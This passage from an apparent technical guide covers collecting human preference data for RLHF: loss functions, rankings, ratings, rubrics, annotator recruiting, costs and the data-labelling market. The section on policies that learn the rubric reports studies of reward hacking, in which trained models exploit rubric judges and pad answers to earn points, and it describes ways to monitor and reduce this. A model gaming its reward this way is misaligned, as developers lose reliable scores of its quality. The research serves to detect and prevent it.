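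$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss treats a "much better" pair as three copies of an ordinary one. For the landlord messages, where $\Delta$ is 1.1, a "much better" label gives a margin loss of 2.04 and a scaled loss of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary loss.

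In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scaling the loss by preference strength raised a 70-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while using strength as a margin left it at 91.5. Strength made little difference with DPO, where all three versions of the loss gave ArenaHard scores between 52.6 and 52.9. On this evidence, strength is worth collecting mainly for training a reward model.

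### Rankings

An annotator who ranks $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses produces 36. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes splitting rankings into pairs as common practice.

The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the eight neighbouring pairs in a ranking of nine responses determine the other 28. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking takes 18.5 bits of information to record, while 36 independent choices would take 36 bits. For four responses, the figures are 4.6 and 6 bits.

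A single mistake in a ranking can also reverse several pairwise labels. An annotator who misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last reverses eight. Ouyang and colleagues therefore treated all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example. A team estimating the precision of its results should use the number of rankings as its sample size, rather than the number of pairs.

Ranking makes good use of the time annotators spend reading. One annotator ranking nine responses can provide up to 18.5 bits of information, while comparing eight of them in four separate pairs provides at most four bits. But all the information from the ranking is about one prompt, and annotators can take a long time to order responses of nearly equal quality.

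### Ratings and choices for the same responses

A separate rating gives one response an absolute score. On the five-point scale in Lambert's textbook, response B would get a 2, for "partially correct but confusing or incomplete". A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two levels. Rating $K$ responses takes $K$ judgements. A reward model learns from these ratings by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and each rating. The main weaknesses are that two responses of similar quality often get the same mark, and one annotator's 4 may be another's 3.

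Ratings and direct choices can give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both forms separately for 500 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. In 58% of cases, people's ratings implied a different result from their direct choice. That figure includes cases where one form gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. Different people's direct choices matched only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one person chose a tie.

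The form of the evaluation affected which training data looked better. Bansal and his co-authors used GPT-3.5 to produce ratings and choices, trained a reward model on each, and used each model to select responses in best-of-N sampling. When people evaluated the results by direct comparison, the model trained on choices gave a gain of 11.2 percentage points over the base model, and the one trained on ratings gave 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the gains were 4 points for choices and 5 for ratings. An evaluation in the same form as the training data may therefore exaggerate that data's advantage.

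*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a cleaner comparison, with better responses and at least three annotators for most pairs. Annotators rated both responses on five qualities, then said which they preferred and by how much. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of this data.

| Training signal | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
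| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled choices | 93.7 |

Ratings and graded choices were about equally useful, and training on one after the other worked best. Extrapolating the change from the first model to the second then raised the combined score to 94.1. The choices added detail that the ratings had missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the strength of a choice correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of that correlation may come from the procedure, since annotators who have just rated one response 4 and the other 2 are unlikely to choose the one they rated lower.

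Ratings also make it easier to filter instruction data. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 predicts scores on roughly that scale, so a team can keep every response that scores above 3. Scores from the project's best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, with no comparable threshold.

### Critiques and edits

A written critique records why a response is better or where it fails. *RLHF Deciphered* describes free-form language feedback as more informative, but notes that using it in training is not straightforward. Wang and colleagues also found this when they trained models to write the annotators' reasons before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the better response. The training data covered only about 6,600 tasks and the reasons were loosely structured, so a larger or more uniform set might give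 better results. Even if a team never trains on the reasons, it can read them to find out whether annotators have misunderstood the guidelines.

An edit is easier to use. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as a special case of a comparison. An annotator can improve a response, which makes the original the rejected one, or deliberately damage it, which makes the original the chosen one. A payroll specialist could correct response B by adding one sentence and the second amount. The two versions would then differ almost only in the mistake, and the corrected one could also serve as instruction data. Editing requires the specialist to write as well as read, so it makes most sense where no model produces a good response.

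### Thirty legal tasks judged two ways

Rubrics and comparisons compete most directly in specialist work, where experts' time is expensive and no automatic check exists. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to use both. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included analysing a court order and drafting client advice on a merger.

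Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels of quality. It was prompted to make six attributes, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis, all excellent, all good or all intermediate. Lawyers alternated between scoring an output from each level against a rubric written by legal experts on one task and comparing three such outputs in pairs on the next, with no option for a tie. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

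| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 when two adjacent levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. Guessing would average 0, so the rubrics did only slightly better than chance.

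The figure of 0.908 pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels, so it can be this high even if individual lawyers were often wrong. If each lawyer is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling the rubric scores did not help in the same way, because extra annotators cannot correct a rubric that measures the wrong things. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

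A comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score, but the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of responses. At the median times, comparing all 15 pairs among six responses takes 29 minutes, and scoring all six takes 28.

Length complicates the result because the intended better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Always choosing the longer output would have identified the intended better one more often than the lawyers did. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker output in 300 comparisons with one longer than the excellent output, and 12 of the lawyers repeated those comparisons. The share of choices for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

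If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the whole drop comes from reversing the lengths, and length contributed half of that drop, or 13.3 points, to the original 70.3%. Those points make up about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With equal lengths, lawyers would have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring, and extra length in legal work can reflect extra analysis.

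Other features of the design limit the conclusion. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. The experiment tested only one set of rubrics, and better rubrics might have recovered the intended order. All the lawyers and tasks came from commercial practice in the United States. The time saving is therefore better established than the accuracy advantage. Still, eight language models repeated the judgements, and all of them matched the intended order more often with comparisons, so the lawyers' fatigue does not explain the result.

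### What a rubric adds

A rubric can score each quality on a scale or reduce the judgement to yes-or-no checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these analytic and atomic rubrics. Most recent work on training uses atomic rubrics, like this one for the payroll question.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the amount depends on the contract | 4 | Yes | No |
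| Gives 1,733.33 for calendar days | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 1,654.55 for working days | 2 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds no general background | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 0.4. The team can trace B's low score to two failures, which it cannot do with a bare label. A comparison also covers only A and B, while a language model can apply the rubric to every response the policy writes to this prompt during training.

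*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investment company Vanguard used a rubric to apply a small amount of expert grading to a large training set. Specialists graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria and checked a judge model's scores against the specialists' grades. The judge then scored more than 600,000 rewrites, eight for each of 79,000 training questions. Training with a reward that combined these scores with an automatic measure of search results improved the rate at which the top three results included an answer by up to 6%, compared with simple pass-or-fail rewards. This gain is only indirect evidence for the rubric, because the automatic measure may have contributed to it and the questions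 covered general knowledge rather than finance.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) test expert rubrics on a larger scale in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. They work for Surge AI, which sells human-made training data. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts for tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Each prompt has many interlocking requirements and comes with 10 to 40 criteria.

The process for writing a criterion is worth copying:

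1. The author reads several responses and restates what the user wants and why.
2. The author writes the criterion, grades a reference response by hand, and checks that the judge model agrees.
3. If the two disagree because the wording is ambiguous, the author revises it.
4. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to "his heart". The author had to specify that alliteration meant the deliberate repetition of stressed initial consonants.

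After training on about 900 of the prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met 73.4% of the criteria on the remaining prompts, up from 57.9%. A Qwen model roughly 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The trained model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two outside tests of instruction following. These figures come from a single training run, with no comparison run on model-written rubrics for the same prompts. Both outside tests also use rubrics, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

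### Who writes the criteria

Expert rubrics are expensive, and a language model can draft one in seconds. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy judge models lose by using their own rubrics instead of human ones. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics. Judge models then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, and with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges in this test.

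| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 58.0% with its own rubric and stayed near 57% when it sampled many rubrics. With two random human criteria, it reached 75.4%.

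The model-written rubrics mostly checked the wrong things. The five methods of generating them recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that invents a 3% rate passes and one that asks for the rate fails. The payroll team would have the same problem with its 1,200 prompts that omit a fact or contain a mistaken assumption.

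The gap of about 27 points applies to difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with multi-requirement prompts, flawed reasoning, and rejected responses that were longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, several judges did worse than guessing on these pairs. A human rubric would have less to correct on ordinary pairs.

Expert rubrics worked well in *RubricBench* and badly in *JudgmentBench*, most likely because the responses differed in different ways. Many pairs in *RubricBench* contain a response that breaks a definite requirement, which a yes-or-no check can catch. The legal outputs in *JudgmentBench* differed in how deeply and precisely they treated the same points, and both often passed or failed the same criterion. Neither team tested this explanation.

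### Policies that learn the rubric

A policy can exploit the mistakes of a judge that uses a rubric, just as it can exploit those of a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

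Stronger and weaker judges made similar mistakes. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited points that were only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria and stating the exact answer should reduce all three mistakes.

A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger training judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

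*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to adding up the criteria. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

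| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed criteria replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. It had learned to add whatever earned points easily. Before any training, the researchers had edited answers to see how the reward would change. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

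The payroll rubric can be exploited in the same way. If its author adds six one-point criteria for things like a friendly greeting, a table and an offer of further help, and response B meets all six while response A meets none, both responses score 10 out of 16. If the rubric's first three criteria count only when a response meets all of them, B's score falls to 8 and A's stays at 10.

Grouping the medical criteria in this way, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The version in the table also rewrote each group and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The model trained on that version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. In writing and dialogue, however, judges without a rubric mostly preferred the model trained on summed criteria.

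Teams can also intervene during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that drops a random subset of criteria at every step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. It also proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. To monitor the problem, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same new responses every 20 steps. If the gap between their scores widens, the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. Both judges use the rubric, so a team also needs some comparisons made without it to find out what it omits.

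### Matching the form to the task

The payroll team would use graded choices for its 6,000 pairs, because a wrong amount matters far more than a stiff tone. Specialists could then write rubrics for the questions about correcting past mistakes, where they can list what a safe answer must contain.

| Kind of task | Suitable form | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, persuasion and other qualities that are hard to list | Binary choice | It is quick, but the team should check whether length decides the winner |
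| Advice in which some mistakes matter much more than others | Graded choice | A reward model can give strong preferences more weight |
| Short responses that one person can read together | Ranking | One reading settles many pairs, which are not independent |
| Filtering instruction data or tracking quality across prompts | Separate ratings | The scores keep roughly the same meaning from prompt to prompt |
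| Finding out why annotators disagree | Written critique | A sample is enough |
| Behaviour that current models rarely produce | Edit | It supplies the missing good response |
| Detailed instructions and professional procedures | Expert-written rubric | A model can apply it during training, with regular checks by people or judges who do not see it |
| Answers that a program can check | Verifiable reward | The team can save its annotators for other tasks |

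## Recruiting annotators and paying for the work

The payroll team has chosen graded comparisons for its 6,000 pairs and now needs people to make them. It could use crowd workers, train its own team, hire specialists through a vendor, or ask the office managers who use the software. These groups differ widely in price and in which mistakes they can notice.

| Source | Screening and training | Pay | Can judge | Likely to miss |
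|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | A short test and written instructions | Low, by the task or the hour | Tone, clarity, simple instructions | Wrong amounts and outdated rules |
| Trained in-house team | Trial labels that the developers check, then regular feedback | Hourly or salaried | Fine distinctions in the guidelines | Errors in subjects the team has not learned |
| Specialists through a vendor | Credentials, an interview and a trial task | Tens to hundreds of dollars an hour | Technical errors and dangerous omissions | What confuses a beginner |
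| The product's users | None | Usually none | Whether the answer met their need | Errors that take expertise to spot |

### What each group can judge

Crowd workers are suited to judgements that any careful reader can make, such as which of two messages to a landlord is clearer. They are a poor choice for judging answers about payroll deductions, because most of them would have to guess whether an amount is right, and people who guess tend to judge an answer by how confident it sounds.

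The conditions of low-paid data work can make the labels worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear performance measures. Unpaid training gives people a reason to skim the guidelines. Someone who spends half an hour reading them unpaid, then labels for two hours at $15 an hour, earns $12 an hour overall. A team that wants annotators to read the guidelines should pay them for that time.

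A trained team costs more to set up, but the developers can correct misunderstandings directly. OpenAI used such a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It screened candidates partly by comparing their labels with its researchers' labels, looking for about 75% agreement, and by grading the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts.

A screening test has to be long enough to separate good candidates from lucky ones. Suppose a test has 40 pairs with known answers and a pass mark of 30. A candidate who is right 85% of the time fails about 3% of the time, and one who is right 65% of the time passes about 12% of the time. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, the weaker candidate passes about 25% of the time. At five minutes a pair, the 40-pair test takes three hours and 20 minutes.

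Vendors screen specialists mainly for what they know. Josh Dzieza describes this screening at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her CV. The job offer came weeks later and required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

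Credentials are weak evidence that someone will apply the guidelines consistently, so the payroll team should give specialists the same 40-pair test as everyone else. It should also check that they have worked in the right country, since a payroll expert from elsewhere may confidently apply the wrong rules. Specialists may also prefer terse answers that an office manager with no payroll training could not follow. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited a separate pool of people for each kind of task to cover its range of subjects, and the payroll team could likewise keep its specialists for requests that need them.

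Vendors also supply annotators without specialist expertise. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan published an email from Mercor inviting him to join a network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning.

Users know what they wanted, while annotators have to infer it from the prompt. Lambert describes several ways to collect users' judgements. An application can show two responses and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Some developers train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

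User feedback is cheap but noisy. Lambert describes ChatGPT offering him two responses with nearly the same content. He also notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, so a vote can reflect the interface as well as the answer. In the payroll product, a manager can say whether an explanation was easy to follow, but may not find out that a deduction was wrong until an employee complains. Small products also struggle to collect enough feedback. If users answer 2% of requests to compare two responses, the company must send 300,000 requests to get 6,000 labels.

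### A vendor contract from start to finish

According to Lambert, data vendors have a limited supply of annotators and give priority to customers that are well known or have large budgets, sometimes offering them discounts on the first batches, so a new buyer may have to wait. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly, so a team that plans to publish its dataset has to negotiate permission before signing.

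The two sides then agree on instructions and a schedule. The buyer has to book annotators with scarce skills, such as coding or mathematical reasoning, weeks ahead. Before the first delivery, the buyer needs a working training pipeline and evaluations, because the vendor will want to know quickly what is wrong with its data. If the buyer needs a month to train on the first batch, it cannot give useful feedback during a six-week contract.

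Lambert's example of a small contract, with the six weeks of deliveries described earlier, costs about $500,000. If the weekly deliveries were equal, each would cost about $83,000. The first two are mainly for calibration, and rejecting half the data in them would waste the same amount. A buyer can limit this loss by making the early batches smaller and by agreeing in advance who pays for rejected work.

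Teams hope to see the data improve their model by the fourth or fifth week, but this does not always happen, especially when a team is using human preferences for the first time. The contract continues anyway, and the team keeps paying to compare responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

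### Why delay is costly

Postponing the work is also difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Meanwhile, the developer keeps training the model, so the responses waiting for labels start to show behaviour it no longer has.

The payroll questions that omit a necessary fact show how much a late batch can lose. In the earlier example, the starting model guessed the fact 70% of the time and asked for it 20% of the time. After training at $\beta = 1$, it guessed 24% and asked 69%. A round of 2,000 pairs contains 400 of these questions. The table gives the expected number of pairs of each kind if the two responses are independent samples.

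| Pair | Responses from the old model | Responses from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Both guess | 196 | 23 |
| One guesses, one asks | 112 | 132 |
| Both ask | 16 | 190 |
| Any other combination | 76 | 54 |

If annotators receive the old responses, they spend about half their time on these questions choosing between two guesses. With new responses, both answers would ask for the missing fact in nearly half the pairs, and the model could learn from the labels to ask more clearly.

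The team can send fresh responses only if its sampling system is ready and the vendor can accept them at short notice. Otherwise the team must pause training until the labels arrive, or accept that they will be partly out of date. Old pairs are more useful for training a reward model than for DPO. According to Lambert, buying written answers for supervised fine-tuning involves much less time pressure.

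### Costing the payroll project

The simplest cost estimate multiplies the number of labels by the time each takes and the hourly rate. Three labels on each of 6,000 pairs make 18,000 labels. At five minutes each, they take 1,500 hours, which costs $90,000 at an illustrative $60 an hour.

That sum covers only accepted labels. Suppose the team hires 20 of 30 candidates, pays all 30 for the screening test, gives each recruit six hours of training, and rejects one label in six during the main collection. It also pays for the two pilots of 120 pairs, with two people labelling each pair.

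| Item | Hours | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 accepted labels | 1,500 | $90,000 |
| 3,600 rejected labels | 300 | $18,000 |
| Screening 30 candidates | 100 | $6,000 |
| Training 20 annotators | 120 | $7,200 |
| Two pilots | 40 | $2,400 |
| Total pay | 2,060 | $123,600 |
| Vendor's margin, if 40% of pay | – | $49,440 |
| Total | – | $173,040 |

Each finished pair costs about $29, nearly twice the $15 implied by the simple estimate. The total leaves out the developers' own time, the cost of generating responses, and the reference sheet that annotators use to check amounts. To finish the main collection in six weeks, the 20 annotators would each have to work 15 hours a week.

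The time per label is the least certain number. A manager's question about a missed deadline may take two minutes to judge, while a correction covering several months of wrong pay may take 20. The team should time annotators during the pilots, because each extra minute per accepted label adds 300 hours and $18,000 before any margin.

Pay varies even more than time. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that contractors on a Mercor project called Musen earned $21 an hour in 2025. *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for highly qualified people. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, October 2026) lists lower maximum rates for other specialists than for these attorneys. The next table applies these rates to the same 1,500 hours, excluding rejected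 work and a vendor's margin.

| Hourly rate | Cost of 6,000 pairs | Pairs that $90,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| $21 | $31,500 | 17,142 |
| $60 | $90,000 | 6,000 |
| $150 | $225,000 | 2,400 |
| $400 | $600,000 | 900 |

Whether a more expensive annotator is worth the money depends on the errors each annotator would make. Under the earlier formula for random slips, a label with a 10% flip rate is worth about 2.6 labels with a 25% flip rate. A specialist at $150 an hour costs 2.5 times as much as an annotator at $60, so at those flip rates and the same working speed, the two would be about equally good value. The formula does not apply to errors caused by a rule that none of the cheaper annotators know.

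A mixed team can keep specialist costs down. Suppose specialists paid $150 an hour judge only the 1,000 pairs about correcting past mistakes, and annotators paid $60 an hour judge the other 5,000. The accepted labels then cost $112,500, half as much as using specialists for everything. If each label on the correction pairs takes 15 minutes instead of five, the total rises to $187,500, so the team should time these pairs separately before setting the budget.

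The team could also buy fewer repeated labels. Labeling every pair once and a random 1,000 pairs two more times would take 8,000 labels and cost $40,000 at $60 an hour. The team could still estimate how often annotators disagree from that sample, but most pairs would have only one label.

### The market in 2026

Demand has shifted towards people with professional experience. According to Dzieza, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in fields where it can't be checked automatically, such as financial analysis and advertising. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (November 2025) describes bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some of whom earned hundreds of dollars an hour from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing.

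Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or a little over two hours' work at $60 an hour, so the highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what most contractors take home. In November 2026, the company's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but if about 30,000 of them are working on a given day, only roughly one in 170 has work.

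Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese model developers and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in December 2026 from the team that refines models for the leading laboratories. The company said it was still investing in this business and was restructuring the team around customers' changing needs.

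In April, Sama, an annotation company that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a company letter to creditors cited in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

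Low-paid work continues despite the arrival of the specialists. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes underpaid Kenyan workers who still train and moderate AI systems, and the Data Labelers Association, which is campaigning for better treatment.

### Cancelled projects and lost continuity

Hundreds of people worked on Katya's first Mercor project, writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took several hours, and nobody told her which company the data were for. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a training call that started in 45 minutes. She joined the call and then worked until she had to sleep.

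Other workers in Dzieza's feature waited online for tasks without knowing how long the work would last, and asked each other whether they could go to bed. In a Longreads excerpt, Dzieza writes that making decent money takes speed, luck, the right expertise and good scores on each platform's productivity measures. People who expect the work to vanish have a reason to do as much as possible while it lasts, even when they are tired. Neither account measures how this affects the labels, but annotators are probably less careful in their tenth hour of comparisons than in their first.

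Cancelling a project can affect thousands of people at once. Mercor's Musen project had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Several workers said they had recently heard it would continue until the end of 2025, but Mercor ended it in November and offered contractors another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor called the information inaccurate but did not specify which details it disputed. Ngo reports that the company had attributed the closure to changes in the project's scope.

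If the work stops suddenly, the buyer loses what the annotators have learned about the guidelines. If the payroll team lost all 20 people halfway through, screening and training their replacements would take another 220 hours and cost $13,200, not counting the delay. The new annotators might also judge differently. If they started at the same time as a new version of the assistant, the team could not tell whether a change in the labels came from the model or the annotators.

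A contract can reduce this risk with a notice period, a guaranteed number of hours and an overlap between old and new annotators. During the overlap, both groups label the same 100 pairs, and the team discusses any consistent differences before the old annotators leave. Collecting one label per pair from each group takes less than 17 hours in total and costs $1,000. Paying a few regular annotators during slow weeks may also be cheaper than recruiting again, since five unused hours cost $300 per person.

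### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents about the work. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said using AI was common, and another admitted to doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

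These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Dismissal figures leave out people who were not caught, and contractors who see many suspicious cases may be wrong about some of them.

When annotators use a chatbot to choose their labels, the buyer pays a person's rate for a model's label. If three annotators put the same pair into the same chatbot, their agreement makes the label look unusually reliable, even though all three answers came from one model. The label will also be recorded as human judgement, so a later comparison between human and AI feedback would be misleading.

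Annotators' use of AI is difficult to detect. One document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work that arrives very quickly, and they judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and they do not tell annotators what raised their suspicion, in case that helps people hide their AI use.

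Dismissing every annotator whom a detector flags for chatbot use can remove more honest annotators than dishonest ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 annotators use a chatbot, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 people who used a chatbot and about 48 who did not. If the evidence is kept secret, an honest annotator who is accused also cannot respond to it.

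When annotators only choose between A and B, a reviewer has no prose to inspect, so timing and short written reasons are more useful. The payroll team could ask annotators to name the amount or rule that decided each comparison. A chatbot can write such a reason too, but a payroll specialist can check it against the reference sheet.

Annotators can also produce bad labels without using a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. If 5% of labels come from people choosing at random, the labels' overall lean towards the better response shrinks by 5%, and the team needs about 11% more labels to make up for it. If those people always pick the worse response, the lean shrinks by 10% and the team needs about 23% more. As the contractor suspected, a few such people cannot ruin a large dataset,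 but they can do more harm in a small one, particularly if one of them labels most of the pairs on a rare topic. The payroll team should therefore spread each type of request across many annotators.

### What research papers disclose

Readers of a published dataset often cannot tell whether its creators managed any of this well. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences and in a leading journal in the field. The tasks include all kinds of human labelling, not only preference pairs.

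| Detail about the annotation | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| The guidelines themselves | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers also often omit what annotators were paid and how they settled disagreements. A reader may learn that "experts" labelled 5,000 items but not whether anyone explained the task to them. Studies that use people to evaluate models disclose less than studies that build datasets, although their main conclusions often depend on the annotators' judgements.

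Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract these details, after testing it on 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. The model matched the agreed answers for 79.9% of the details, while two people working independently matched each other for 79.2%. Careful expert annotation can be expensive even outside the commercial market. Preparing the hand-coded set took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €88 a task.

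The percentages may overstate how fully papers describe annotation, because the researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". Papers that mention annotation there probably describe it more fully than others. A missing detail also does not prove that a team skipped the step, since it may have trained its annotators well without reporting it.

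In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation, but it has not solved the problem. Reporting had already been improving. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump when the checklist was introduced, and progress slowed afterwards. Preference data for language models are even more opaque. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both their complete human preference data and their collection methods.

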